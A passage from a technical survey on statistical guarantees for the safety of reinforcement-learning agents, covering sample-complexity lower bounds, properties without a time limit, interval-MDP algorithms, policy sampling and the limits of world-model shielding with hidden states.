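For some questions the factor |S| is unavoidable. Suppose an action can lead from one state to any of 1,000 others, and the analyst wants to use a single estimated row to judge every possible set of unsafe states. After one step, the violation probability is the probability of landing in the unsafe set. The largest error over all sets is, by definition, the total variation distance between the estimated row and the true row, so all her answers can be within ε only if that distance is at most ε.

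*Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, for any estimator of a row of the transition matrix, some distributions over |S| next states give an error of order √(|S|/m) after m visits, with at least some fixed probability. An error of at most ε therefore requires on the order of |S|/ε² visits.

Fixing the property doesn't make estimation easier unless the policy is fixed too. Suppose each of the 1,000 next states has two actions, one that moves into the pit and one that moves away from it. Each policy then corresponds to the set of states from which the agent enters the pit, so the 2^1,000 policies cover every possible set of unsafe states. Estimating the violation probability of every policy is therefore as hard as estimating the whole row.

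*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) proved a lower bound for whole systems. The agent first explores without reward. It then receives arbitrary reward functions and must find a policy within ε of the best for each, using only the data it has collected. Avoiding unsafe states is a special case in which the reward function penalizes entering one.

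Collecting enough data to plan for any reward function, without knowing it in advance, provably takes at least on the order of |S|²|A|H²/ε² episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. For a single reward function known in advance, the number is smaller by a factor of |S|, at |S||A|H²/ε² up to logarithms.

The proof starts from a system in which the agent knows everything except where each action leads from one particular state. Every action from that state leads to one of many end states, with almost equal probabilities. Each reward function gives different values to the end states, and the best action depends on the small differences between these probabilities. An agent that answers correctly for exponentially many reward functions must have learned an amount of information about each action proportional to the number of end states. Jin and colleagues then obtain the second factor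 of |S| by placing many copies of the initial state at the bottom of a binary tree, all leading to the same end states, and choosing rewards that send the agent to each of the copies in turn.

In this construction, one factor of |S| is the number of states whose transitions the agent has to learn, and the other is the number of states those transitions can lead to. On the slippery grid the second number is 4, not 25, so the lower bound doesn't imply that the analyst needs enough samples to estimate all 25 entries in every row of the transition matrix.

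A lower bound on finding a nearly optimal policy also applies, up to a constant factor, to estimating the violation probability of every policy. If an analyst could estimate all of these probabilities to within ε, she could pick the policy with the best estimate, and its true violation probability would be at most 2ε from the optimum.

Jin and colleagues left open whether a short list of reward functions, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would need less exploration. Ridel and Cohen describe later work showing that it does. If the number of reward functions is at most polynomial in |S|, |A| and H, the factor |S| disappears, as it did for the list of M policies on the grid. They also prove a lower bound of order |S|²|A|H³/ε² for systems whose transition probabilities may change from step to step, where the agent has to learn a separate table for each step. An earlier algorithm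 already achieved this bound up to logarithmic factors, so the amount of exploration such systems require is known up to those factors. The floor of the grid doesn't change during an episode, so the relevant bound is the one with H².

These formulas overstate the effect of the horizon on a violation probability because they allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, so the total can reach H, whereas a violation counts only once. Rescaling the total to at most 1 removes the factor H². The lower bound then becomes |S|²|A|/ε², as given in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ridel and Cohen report that a 2021 algorithm by Zhang and colleagues matches the lower bound for unchanging transitions up to logarithmic factors.

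If these episodes visited all pairs equally often, each pair would receive on the order of H|S|/ε² visits. *RECREG* requires H²|S|/ε², again ignoring logarithms, so its bound is probably larger than necessary by a factor of about H. The comparison isn't exact, because the 2021 algorithm finds nearly optimal policies without having to estimate the value of every policy.

### Pairs that the agent rarely reaches

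All the visit counts so far apply to every state-action pair, including those that hardly affect the result. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that requiring accuracy in every state is a strong assumption and suggest that the safety-relevant states may be enough. A refined version of the simulation lemma shows how much each pair matters. If the proof uses the table's probabilities x̂ in the first sum and the true transition probabilities in the second, following the errors through the episode gives

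error ≤ Σ_(s,a) N(s, a) · α(s, a)

Here α(s, a) is the error in the row for the pair (s, a), and N(s, a) is the average number of times the real agent uses that pair in an episode. The values of N add up to at most n, so the formula gives nα again when all rows are equally inaccurate. A pair that the agent uses once in 100 episodes adds at most 0.01 to the error, even if its row is completely wrong.

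For a guarantee over all policies, the analyst has to consider the highest probability with which any policy could reach a state. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if every policy has at most a tiny probability of reaching it then. The grid has 25 × 20 = 500 combinations of cell and step. If no policy reaches a combination with probability above 0.00005, its row can add at most 0.00005 to the error. Even if all 500 were this rare, together they would add at most 0.025, which is half of ε.

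The remaining states also need visits, and random wandering can take exponentially long to reach some of them. Jin and colleagues therefore have the agent learn a separate set of policies for each combination of state and step, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and no other reward. To collect data, the agent picks one of these policies at random for each episode. At each step, it then takes every action in each of the remaining states at least 1/(2|S||A|H) times as often as any policy could. This fraction is 1/4,000 on the grid.

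Ridel and Cohen replace the separate learning problems with a single one, in which they approximately maximise the sum of the logarithms of the pairs' visit probabilities. Since the logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, neglecting any pair greatly reduces the sum. Both methods need a place where the agent can fall safely, because they deliberately send the agent to the edge of the pit and have it try every action there.

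## Properties without a time limit and guarantees over all policies

Without a time limit, the error of ε/n that an analyst can allow in each row of a transition table shrinks to zero. Counting violations has a similar problem, because she has to stop each episode at some point, and an agent that has not fallen by then may fall later.

A fall within n steps is also a fall in the unlimited episode, so any lower confidence limit on the n-step violation probability still holds for the unlimited episode. But to certify a system as safe, a designer needs an upper limit.

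### A hidden exit

Suppose the agent walks back and forth between two cells in a corner, far from the pit. On one floor, the agent can never fall into the pit from these cells. On another, a loose panel gives way with probability 10^−9 per step and drops the agent into the pit. Over 20 steps, the violation probabilities on the two floors differ by only 2 × 10^−8. Without a time limit, the violation probability is 0 on the first floor and 1 on the second.

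A million clean steps barely help the analyst tell the floors apart, because they occur 99.9% of the time even with the loose panel. However many steps she observes, some loose panel would hold for that long almost every time.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, give an example in which half of all episodes reach a goal state and the other half seem to get stuck in two states, t and u. If u has a transition to the goal, however rare, the agent eventually takes it, so the probability of reaching the goal is 1 instead of 0.5. A small change in a transition probability can therefore cause a large jump in the probability of a property without a time limit, though it causes only a small change when the property has one.

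### Knowledge that makes a guarantee possible

An analyst who knows how long falls take to happen can replace "ever" with a long but finite horizon. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) assumes a limit L on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target in episodes that reach it. At most a fraction L/H of these episodes can take more than H steps, since otherwise the average would exceed L. With the paper's horizon of H = 2(L + 1)/ε, the probability of reaching the target only after H steps is therefore less than ε/2. For L = 20 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is 840 steps. The other ε/2 can be allowed for sampling error, which requires 2,952 episodes. Assuming L = 20 rules out the floor with the loose panel, where L is a billion.

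Other methods use the mixing time, the number of steps after which the agent's position hardly depends on where it started. The number of steps Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm needs is polynomial in the mixing time. Ashok and colleagues object that the mixing time can grow exponentially with the size of the system and is at least as hard to compute as the probability in question.

A 2010 method by Younes, Clarke and Zuliani stops each simulated episode with a fixed probability after every step and gives later falls more weight to compensate for episodes that ended too early. If the stopping probability is too large, a few late falls with huge weights dominate the estimate. How small the probability must be depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, which determines how quickly episodes settle, and finding this eigenvalue is again as hard as the original problem.

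The transition graph is often easier to obtain. It shows which moves have a positive probability, but not how large the probability is. In a finite Markov chain, every episode almost surely enters a bottom strongly connected component, a set of states that it can never leave and keeps revisiting in full. A program can find these components from the graph and end an episode when the agent enters one. If the component contains no unsafe state, the agent will never fall. Every episode then gets a definite verdict, and 738 episodes are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, just as they are with a time limit. But the episodes can be very long. On the floor with the loose panel, they last a billion steps on average.

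In the grey-box setting, the analyst knows the graph but not the probabilities. In the black-box setting she knows neither, and a guarantee usually depends on p_min, a positive lower bound on the probability of every transition that can occur. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that if the analyst knows neither the graph nor p_min, PAC guarantees for properties without a time limit are impossible in general.

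### How many visits show that a region is closed

Suppose the agent seems to be stuck in a region. If a transition leads out of it, the transition starts from some state in the region and has probability at least p_min. The chance that the agent visits this state n times without leaving is at most (1 − p_min)^n. Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

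The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p_min) is negative. For δ = 0.1 and p_min = 1/3, the right-hand side is 5.7, so 6 visits are enough.

| p_min | Visits for δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.000001 | 2.3 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million |

For small p_min, the number of visits is close to ln(1/δ)/p_min, which for δ = 0.05 is the rule of three again.

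Every state in the region needs this many visits, because the analyst doesn't know which states, if any, have an exit. But she doesn't have to divide δ among the states. If the region is not closed, at least one state has an exit, and the probability of missing that exit in all n visits is at most δ.

Daca and colleagues apply this rule while an episode is running, for systems with a fixed policy. They start counting visits once the recently visited states appear to form a closed region. Earlier visits don't count towards the guarantee, because they were used to select the region as a candidate. With p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99% confidence.

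An episode can pass through several candidates, regions that look closed, before it reaches one that is closed, and the program could stop too early at each one. Daca and colleagues therefore raise the required number of visits with each new candidate. If the first candidate gets half of δ, the second a quarter and so on, the total stays below δ, and each further candidate adds only 69 visits per state at p_min = 0.01. A method that fixes the length of its runs in advance from p_min and the number of states would need on the order of (1/p_min)^|S| steps per run, or 10^50 for the 25-cell grid.

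A wrong verdict on a region also changes how many violations are counted. If the program misclassifies up to 1% of episodes, the estimated violation probability can be off by up to one percentage point, in addition to the sampling error.

Whether it is reasonable to assume a known p_min depends on the system. Daca and colleagues mention chemical reactions, where bounds on the reaction rates are usually known, and models written in PRISM's language, where a program can read p_min from the description without building the model. On a real floor, a panel could fail once in a billion steps. An analyst who assumes p_min = 0.001 there will probably declare the corner closed after a few thousand visits, and the stated δ won't reflect her real chance of being wrong.

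She could instead start with a guess and keep lowering it as data accumulates. Eventually the guess falls below the true minimum, but she never finds out when. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) guarantees only that its algorithm approaches an optimal policy as the data grows. It doesn't give a number of samples after which the policy is probably good enough.

### Learning under temporal-logic goals

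The hidden exit also limits what an agent can learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study agents whose goal is to maximise the probability of satisfying a formula in linear temporal logic. They prove that a PAC guarantee with a sample size polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε and 1/δ is possible for every environment if and only if the first H steps of an episode, for some fixed H, always determine whether it satisfies the formula. "Stay out of the pit for 20 steps" meets this condition, but "never fall into the pit" and "eventually reach the exit" don't.

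Their proof compares two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state g and has two actions. Each action leaves the agent in g with probability 1 − p and otherwise moves it to a good state h or a bad state q, where it remains. In the first environment, action 1 leads to h and action 2 leads to q. In the second, these are swapped. The best policy always takes the action that leads to h and reaches h with probability 1.

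Until the agent has left g at least once, the two environments look identical. After N samples, this is still the case with probability at least (1 − p)^N. Whatever the algorithm then chooses, it is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. Its error probability δ must therefore be at least (1 − p)^N / 2, which gives

N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

This bound grows without limit as p approaches zero, even though the environment has only three states. It applies to both "never reach q" and "eventually reach h", and it holds even if the algorithm may sample any state and action directly. It is almost the same as the number of visits that suffices to show a region is closed, with 2δ in place of δ. Someone who knows only p_min can therefore use only slightly fewer visits than that rule requires.

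To check whether existing algorithms behave this way, Yang and colleagues ran several of them with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The smaller p was, the more samples each algorithm needed to find a nearly optimal policy 90% of the time.

Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that even for one fixed policy, samples alone can't establish that it reaches a target with probability 1. They look for a certificate called a ranking supermartingale, which assigns every state a number that is never negative and, outside the target, falls by at least some fixed amount per step on average. Since the number can't keep falling forever, the agent reaches the target with probability 1. They prove that no algorithm can learn such a certificate, or check a given one, with a number of samples that depends only on |S|, |A| and δ.

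If p_min is known, a certificate can be learned. The method estimates a transition table and uses it to calculate the expected number of steps to the target from each state. These numbers provably form a valid certificate for the real system if the table is accurate enough.

Suppose the agent's wheels are stuck in a cell next to the exit, and the table lists a 1% chance per step of getting free. According to the table, the expected number of steps to the exit is 100 from the cell and 0 at the exit. After one step from the cell, the average of this number is 0.99 × 100 = 99, a decrease of 1. If the true chance is only 0.01%, the average still decreases, to 99.99. The certificate is therefore valid for any positive true chance, even if the table is very inaccurate. In the experiments, too, certificates often remained valid when the table was less accurate than the proof requires.

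Yang and colleagues list several ways around their negative result. One can restrict the goal to a finite number of steps, assume a known mixing time or p_min, or accept an interval that may be too wide to be useful. One can also discount later steps in the goal, which has the same effect as ending the episode with a small probability after every step. They conjecture that such goals are learnable when the discount is fixed.

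A discounted goal can give a very different answer, however. If the agent has a 0.1% chance of slipping into the pit at each step, it eventually falls with probability 1. If each episode also has a 1% chance of ending after every step, the agent falls in only 9% of episodes. Lowering the chance of ending to 0.001% raises this to 99%, but choosing a suitable value requires knowing roughly how rare slips are. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) makes a similar criticism of algorithms that translate temporal-logic goals into a form that is easier to learn. The translation is faithful only when its parameter is beyond a threshold that depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so nobody can certify a fixed value in advance.

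### Upper and lower values for every policy

A designer may want to know the highest violation probability of any policy, for instance because the agent will keep learning after the test. She may also want to know the lowest, to find out whether a safe enough policy exists. The grid has about 10^15 policies, too many to test one by one.

In 2019, Ashok and colleagues published an algorithm for this that works without a time limit. For each state, it keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the highest probability of reaching the pit from there. At first L is 0 and U is 1 everywhere except in the pit, where both are 1.

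The algorithm simulates episodes and counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. From the counts it calculates a lower estimate of every transition probability, which is the observed frequency minus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality:

T(s′ | s, a) = max(0, c(s, a, s′)/v(s, a) − √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2v(s, a))))

The counts v and c are those of the transition table, and δ_T is the error probability allowed for this one transition. Because of the margins, the lower estimates for an action add up to less than 1. The algorithm treats the missing probability as harmless when it calculates L and as a certain fall when it calculates U:

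L(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · L(s′)

U(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · U(s′) + 1 − Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a)

A state's value is the largest value among its actions, or the smallest if the designer wants the safest policy. Repeating the calculation carries information about the pit back to the start state.

In Ashok and colleagues' example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. Suppose that 1 of the first 5 samples reaches the target and 4 reach the dead end. With δ_T = 0.1 the margin is 0.48, so the lower estimate is 0 for the target and 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 for the dead end. If the algorithm has already identified the dead end, the upper bound U falls from 1 to 0.68. After 500 samples the margin is below 0.05, and the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee, published in 2014, needs more than a billion steps in this example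 before it first changes either bound.

On its own, this update can leave U too high forever. On the floor without a loose panel, the agent can walk between the two corner cells in either direction, so U stays at 1 in each cell as long as it is 1 in the other. More data on these moves doesn't lower either value.

The algorithm therefore searches for end components, which are regions where the agent can choose actions that keep it inside forever and let it reach every state from every other. Staying in such a region never leads to the pit, so the risk there can't exceed that of the most dangerous action that leads out. The algorithm lowers U to that action's upper value, or to 0 if no action leads out. In the black-box setting it first requires n = ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min) visits to every state-action pair that seems to stay inside, since an overlooked exit would make U too low.

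The algorithm keeps the total error probability below δ by dividing δ among all transitions. The number of next states per action is unknown but can't exceed 1/p_min, so each transition's share, δ_T, is δ · p_min divided by the number of state-action pairs. With δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.001, δ_T is 5 × 10^−7 on the grid, and each pair in an end component needs 14,502 visits. If the analyst knows that every action has at most four next cells, δ_T rises to 1.25 × 10^−4.

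The algorithm alternates between simulating episodes and recalculating both values from scratch. The first recalculation gets half of δ, the second a quarter and so on, so the total probability of error stays below δ. After the first round, the algorithm picks the actions that look best under the current bounds, so when the target is the pit, the agent heads for the places where it seems most likely to fall. This finds the worst policy efficiently in a simulator, but makes the algorithm unsuitable for a real robot that has to stay intact.

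The user can stop at any time and get an interval with the stated error probability, though possibly one from 0 to 1.

### Results in 2019

Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm on 16 combinations of a model and a property, allowing 30 minutes for each. The table shows the width of the resulting interval for six of these combinations. An interval of width 1 gives no information.

| Model | States | Only p_min known | Number of next states also known |
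|---|---|---|---|
| ij-3 | 7 | 0.0017 | 0 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 1 | 0 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.87 | 0 |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 |
| mdsm-1 | 62,245 | 1 | 0.096 |

When the algorithm was given only p_min, the width fell below 0.1 in 6 of the 16 cases, and in 5 it stayed at 1. When it was also given the number of next states for each action, the width was below 0.1 in 14 cases after 6 minutes and below 0.01 in 15 cases after 30 minutes. The number of steps the 2014 algorithm requires before its first update has roughly 17 to 182,517 digits, depending on the model.

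If the algorithm knows the number of next states, it can tell when all of them have appeared in the data. It can then recognise an end component without thousands of further visits. It also no longer has to treat the missing probability as a certain fall, because that probability can only belong to next states it has already seen, so U drops at once if none of them is dangerous.

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard it is to get a useful interval. The black-box version got one for rabin-3 after exploring only 4% of the states, but got none for philosophers-3, which has far fewer states. Ashok and colleagues expect the next bottleneck to be systems in which the agent can return to every state but rarely visits some state-action pairs, because those pairs need as many visits as the others.

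### Using the structure of the system

To find the highest violation probability that an interval MDP permits, a program first gives every next state the lowest probability in its interval. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and filling each one up to its upper limit. The 2019 update is a cruder version that ignores the upper limits.

On the grid, the agent fell 10 times in 2,048 attempts to move along the edge. With δ_T = 1.25 × 10^−4, the 2019 update allows a fall probability of up to 12% per step, while the Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 1.4%. If all 20 steps of the walk use this row of transition probabilities, the upper limit on the violation probability is 92% with the 2019 update and 24% with Clopper-Pearson. The true violation probability is 9.5%.

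Better intervals usually save fewer samples than this, because most transitions are not this rare. Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated how many samples are enough in the worst case to estimate the probabilities in a set of benchmark models. Clopper-Pearson intervals alone reduced the number by a factor of 1.28 on average. Also using the structure of the model raised the factor to 1.75, and ignoring the probabilities that don't matter for the property raised it to about 91.

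Using end components is one way to reduce the data needed. The agent can get from any state in an end component to any other with probability 1 if it keeps trying, whatever the individual transition probabilities are. The highest probability of reaching the target is therefore the same from all of these states, and the analyst only needs data on the actions that lead out of the component.

She can also treat a block of states as a single step. In Meggendorfer and colleagues' example, a block contains more than ten unknown probabilities, but the agent can leave it only through two actions in one state. She then needs to estimate only two numbers, the probability of leaving by a particular exit under each action. This helps only for small blocks, because each combination of actions inside the block may need its own estimate, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. The version that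 worked best in their experiments merges a state with its predecessor when only one transition leads to it.

They also measured how many samples a program with all these improvements needs to match the precision that the 2019 method reaches on a fixed set of samples:

| Model and property | Precision | Samples, 2019 method | Samples, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeroconf, deadline | 0.04 | 61,140 | 455 |
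| zeroconf, correct | 0.07 | 8,880 | 112 |
| firewire, deadline | 0.08 | 56,160 | 24,732 |
| pacman, crash | 0.17 | 1,560 | 99 |
| wlan, deadline | 0.91 | 2,483,520 | 179,046 |

The saving in samples was more than tenfold in six of nine cases and 134-fold in the best one. In some cases, though, both methods were far from a useful answer. For the wlan model, the saving was 93%, but a precision of 0.91 leaves the probability almost unknown. The structural savings also depend on knowing the transition graph, so in the black-box setting the analyst first has to use samples to find it.

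### Intervals that remain valid as data arrives

These programs collect samples, calculate an interval and collect more samples if the interval is too wide. Kueffner and colleagues found that most earlier methods use the full error probability δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs. If the rounds continue, an ordinary confidence interval will almost certainly exclude the true value in some round, as with repeated looks at a count of violations, and the program may stop in that round.

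Ashok and colleagues avoided this mistake by halving δ from round to round. This is valid but wasteful, because it treats the rounds as if each could fail separately, although they share most of their data.

Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for every visit count at once. They compare several constructions that use the overlap between successive samples. They also test the average value of the next state directly, since the update needs only this number, not the separate probabilities. Another change lets the program update values where it has new data without rebuilding the interval MDP for the whole system.

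They report that their tool needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. The tool assumes that the analyst knows the transition graph and can choose actions freely while sampling, so it doesn't help someone who has only a fixed log.

### Learning bounds for actions and sampling policies

Answering a yes-or-no question may not require an accurate estimate. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that checks whether some policy satisfies a property with probability above a threshold p. For each state, action and number of remaining steps, the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the highest probability of success. While sampling, the agent takes the action with the highest upper bound, so it soon stops trying clearly inferior actions.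 The algorithm answers yes when the lower bound at the initial state exceeds p, and no when the upper bound there falls below p.

The paper describes its approach as model-free Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without a transition table. But its formulas use the observed frequency of every transition, so it needs about as much memory as a method that stores the table. It mainly saves samples, because the agent concentrates on the actions that could change the answer.

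For properties without a time limit, Wang and colleagues check both the property and its negation over longer and longer horizons. The property holds if the agent has reached the target, and the negation holds if it has entered a region from which it can't reach the target. Recognising such a region requires the transition graph, so the hidden exit is still a problem for this method.

Their error bound has the flaw that Kueffner and colleagues describe. The algorithm checks its stopping condition in every round with the same δ, but they claim that the probability of a wrong answer is at most δ times the number of actions. Suppose there is one action, the threshold is 0.5 and the true probability is very slightly lower. The estimate is then almost equally likely to cross either limit first, so the answer is wrong nearly half the time. Dividing δ among the rounds or using a confidence sequence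 would fix the bound.

Lightweight scheduler sampling is another approach, and it doesn't use a table. *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2021) describes it for estimating the lowest probability of staying safe. The analyst draws policies at random, runs episodes under each one to estimate how often the system stays safe, and reports the smallest estimate. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) extends the method to several objectives.

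Sampling policies gives only a lower bound on the worst policy's probability of falling. If a sampled policy falls in 30% of episodes, the worst policy is at least that bad, allowing for sampling error, but a much worse policy may exist even if no sampled policy falls often. When a fraction f of all policies is nearly as bad as the worst, the probability that N random policies include none of them is (1 − f)^N. For f = 1%, 299 random policies include at least one with 95% probability. But if only policies with one particular action in each of ten cells steer the agent into the pit, f on the grid is 4^−10, or about one in a million. The analyst then needs 3.1 million policies for the same 95% probability, each with its own set of episodes.

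Sampling policies at random can therefore show that a system is unsafe, but it can't certify every policy as safe unless the analyst has separate evidence that unsafe policies are common whenever they exist.

Cleaveland and colleagues reduce the number of choices with assumptions such as "a car is safer when it is farther from the obstacle". When their model allows several next states, they drop the ones that are safer under the assumption and keep the pessimistic ones. This made sampling at least ten times more data-efficient in simulations of emergency braking and water tanks. The estimates are provably cautious only if the assumption holds in every state. It didn't quite hold in their examples, but the estimates still did not overstate safety.

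### State-action pairs that are hard to reach

Every guarantee over all policies needs data on state-action pairs that the agent may seldom encounter. If the analyst can only restart the agent from its usual start state, the rarest pair determines how many steps are needed, and the black-box algorithm increases that number. If a pair in an end component accounts for 0.01% of all steps, the agent needs about 145 million steps to visit it the required 14,502 times.

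A different exploration policy can make the pair more common. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) uses only the transition graph to calculate, for each pair, the highest probability of reaching it that any policy can guarantee in the worst case, meaning under the least favourable transition probabilities compatible with the graph. The smallest of these guaranteed probabilities over all pairs is called p_reach. If p_reach is 0.01, an agent that targets the hardest pair reaches it in at least 1% of episodes, so 2,048 visits take at most about 205,000 episodes on average.

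The implementation assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 10^−5, because p_reach could otherwise be zero. The resulting bound can still be far too low to plan with. If reaching a pair takes three moves in a row that could each end in the pit, p_reach may be as small as 10^−15.

If a property has a time limit, the analyst can ignore cells that every policy is very unlikely to reach within that limit. Without a limit, a policy that keeps the agent moving may eventually reach such a cell with probability 1, so she has to collect data there even if the agent reaches it only about once in 10,000 steps.

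## Systems whose states cannot be tabulated

A guarantee based on visit counts needs a finite list of state-action pairs, repeated visits to each pair and a record of the state at every step. The slippery grid meets all of these conditions, but a robot on a real floor, a program that plays a video game from the screen or an AI agent that works with text usually doesn't.

### Why visit counts fail

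Suppose the agent moves on a real floor of 5 by 5 metres instead of the grid, and can stand at any point on it. It will almost never return to exactly the same point, so every visit count is 0 or 1. After one visit, the whole-distribution bound on total variation distance is greater than 1, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1. Rounding positions to the nearest millimetre gives 25 million states, or 9 billion if the agent can also face in any of 360 directions. Each of these states would need thousands or millions of visits.

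Cameras make the problem worse, because a grey image of 64 × 64 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10^9,864 values and still may not show the state. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that their Atari agents receive only the pixels, not the emulator's memory, so many states of the game can produce the same image. Similarly, a picture of the agent on the floor one step from the pit doesn't show whether it is sliding towards the pit or away from it. How often a fall follows this picture depends on how often the agent was sliding towards the pit, and so on the policy that produced the data. As with the unrecorded wet floor, frequencies measured under one policy can be wrong for another.

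A neural world model can make predictions even for states that never occurred in the data. Its developers train it to have a low average prediction error, but the simulation lemma requires a low error in every state. A model can have an average total variation distance of 0.001 if it is exactly right in 99.9% of the recorded steps and completely wrong in the rest. If the old policy seldom went near the pit, the wrong predictions could all be for positions beside it. A new policy that walks along the edge would then depend on those predictions at every step.

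### The AMBS theorem for hidden states

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2023 method, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), uses a world model to judge actions in games whose states are hidden. Their fourth theorem, which is meant to justify this, relies on belief states. An exact belief state is the probability distribution over possible current states, given everything the agent has observed and done. That distribution is too large to store, so a neural network compresses the history into a list of numbers b, which they also call a belief state. The world model predicts the next list, b′.

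Write T for the real system and T̂ for the learned one, and D for total variation distance or a similar measure of how much two distributions differ. The theorem is

D(T(s′ | b), T̂(s′ | b)) ≤ D(T(b′ | b), T̂(b′ | b))

If the model predicts the next belief state accurately, it therefore predicts the next hidden state s′ at least as accurately.

The main premise is that b keeps all the information in the history about the present state, so p(s | history) = p(s | b) exactly. The policy must also choose its actions from b alone, which always holds for an agent that sees only b.

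The proof needs one more premise, which Goodall and Belardinelli don't list. A given b′ must imply the same distribution over hidden states in the real system and in the model. They use this premise when they replace a ratio of belief probabilities with a ratio of joint probabilities for beliefs and states. With it, the real system and the model both produce s′ from b′ by the same random step, which can't increase the distance between two distributions (the data-processing inequality).

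Suppose there are two possible next beliefs, "probably dry" and "probably wet". The floor is wet with probability 2% under the first and 90% under the second. The real system moves to "probably wet" with probability 30% and the model does so with probability 35%, so their distributions over next beliefs are 0.05 apart. The floor is then wet with probability 28.4% in the real system and 32.8% in the model, a distance of 0.044.

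Without the additional premise, the theorem can fail. If the camera always shows the same grey floor, both systems can lead to the same b′ with certainty. The distance between beliefs is then zero, even if the floor is wet 10% of the time in reality and never in the model.

The theorem covers a single step. To get a violation probability over an episode, the analyst has to apply the simulation lemma with beliefs in place of states, and the belief must also show whether a violation has already happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's brakes are broken, which would make every step unsafe, and nothing the agent observes reveals the fault. The probability of a violation is 10% per step and still 10% over 20 steps, because the same fault is present at every step. A simulation that drew a fresh hidden state from the belief at every step would give 88% over the 20 steps. In AMBS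 the agent receives safety labels at every step, so the network can learn to track violations, and a second network learns to predict their cost. The theorem doesn't cover the second network's error.

### What the theorem leaves unmeasured

The theorem bounds one unknown distance by another, so to obtain a guarantee, the analyst would still have to show that the distance between predicted and real beliefs is small. Goodall and Belardinelli say that the training loss of DreamerV3, the world model they use, encodes the objective of making this distance small, but they only hope that their earlier results then apply.

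Visit counts can't provide the missing limit. Part of DreamerV3's latent state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives about 1.5 × 10^48 combinations, and the rest consists of real numbers. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent for 10 million steps, so an agent could have visited at most 10 million latent states.

The training loss doesn't help much either. It uses the KL divergence, which bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2) (Pinsker's inequality). For ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, an exact calculation needs a distance of at most 0.0025 per step, which this bound guarantees only if the KL divergence is at most 0.0000125. DreamerV3 is designed to stop reducing this part of the loss once it falls below 1, where the bound allows a distance of 0.71.

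A loss close to zero is often impossible anyway. DreamerV3 compares its prediction with the latent state it infers after receiving the next image, so the loss includes the system's randomness. On the slippery cell whose outcomes have probabilities of 0.9, 0.075, 0.02 and 0.005, a perfect model that identifies the next cell from the image would still have a loss of 0.39. The analyst can't tell from the loss how much of it comes from chance and how much from model error.

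The settings of AMBS show how accurate the model would have to be. The shield simulates 512 traces and accepts an action if at least 99% of them are safe, which is meant to ensure that the true probability of safety is at least 90%. With an error probability of 0.01, sampling error takes up 0.067 of the 0.09 margin between these two thresholds. The remaining 0.023, spread over 15 simulated steps, allows a distance of about 0.0015 per step. AMBS also uses safety critics, networks that predict the cost of violations after those 15 steps, and their errors take up part of the same margin.

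In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli give proofs mainly for the tabular setting, and they claim safety guarantees for their DreamerV3 version only if the model is correctly calibrated. In the usual sense, predictions of a 5% risk are calibrated if violations follow 5% of them. An analyst can test this by counting, but a calibrated model can still be wrong about individual states. If half of the states have a risk of 10% and the others have none, a model that predicts 5% everywhere is calibrated, but a shield that tolerates a 6% risk would accept every state, including those with a 10% risk.

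Hidden states can also make learning very slow. Suppose every image looks the same, and the pit opens only after one particular sequence of 20 moves. With four possible moves, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, sequences to try. If the agent could see after each move whether it was still on the dangerous sequence, 80 trials would be enough. In 2016, Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford used such constructions to prove that learning with hidden states can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the horizon. Algorithms that avoid this require the observations to reveal enough about the hidden state.

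### Dividing the floor into regions

When the analyst can observe a system's continuous states, she can divide the state space into finitely many regions and count visits to each. States within a region don't all behave alike, so she needs an assumption about how much they can differ.

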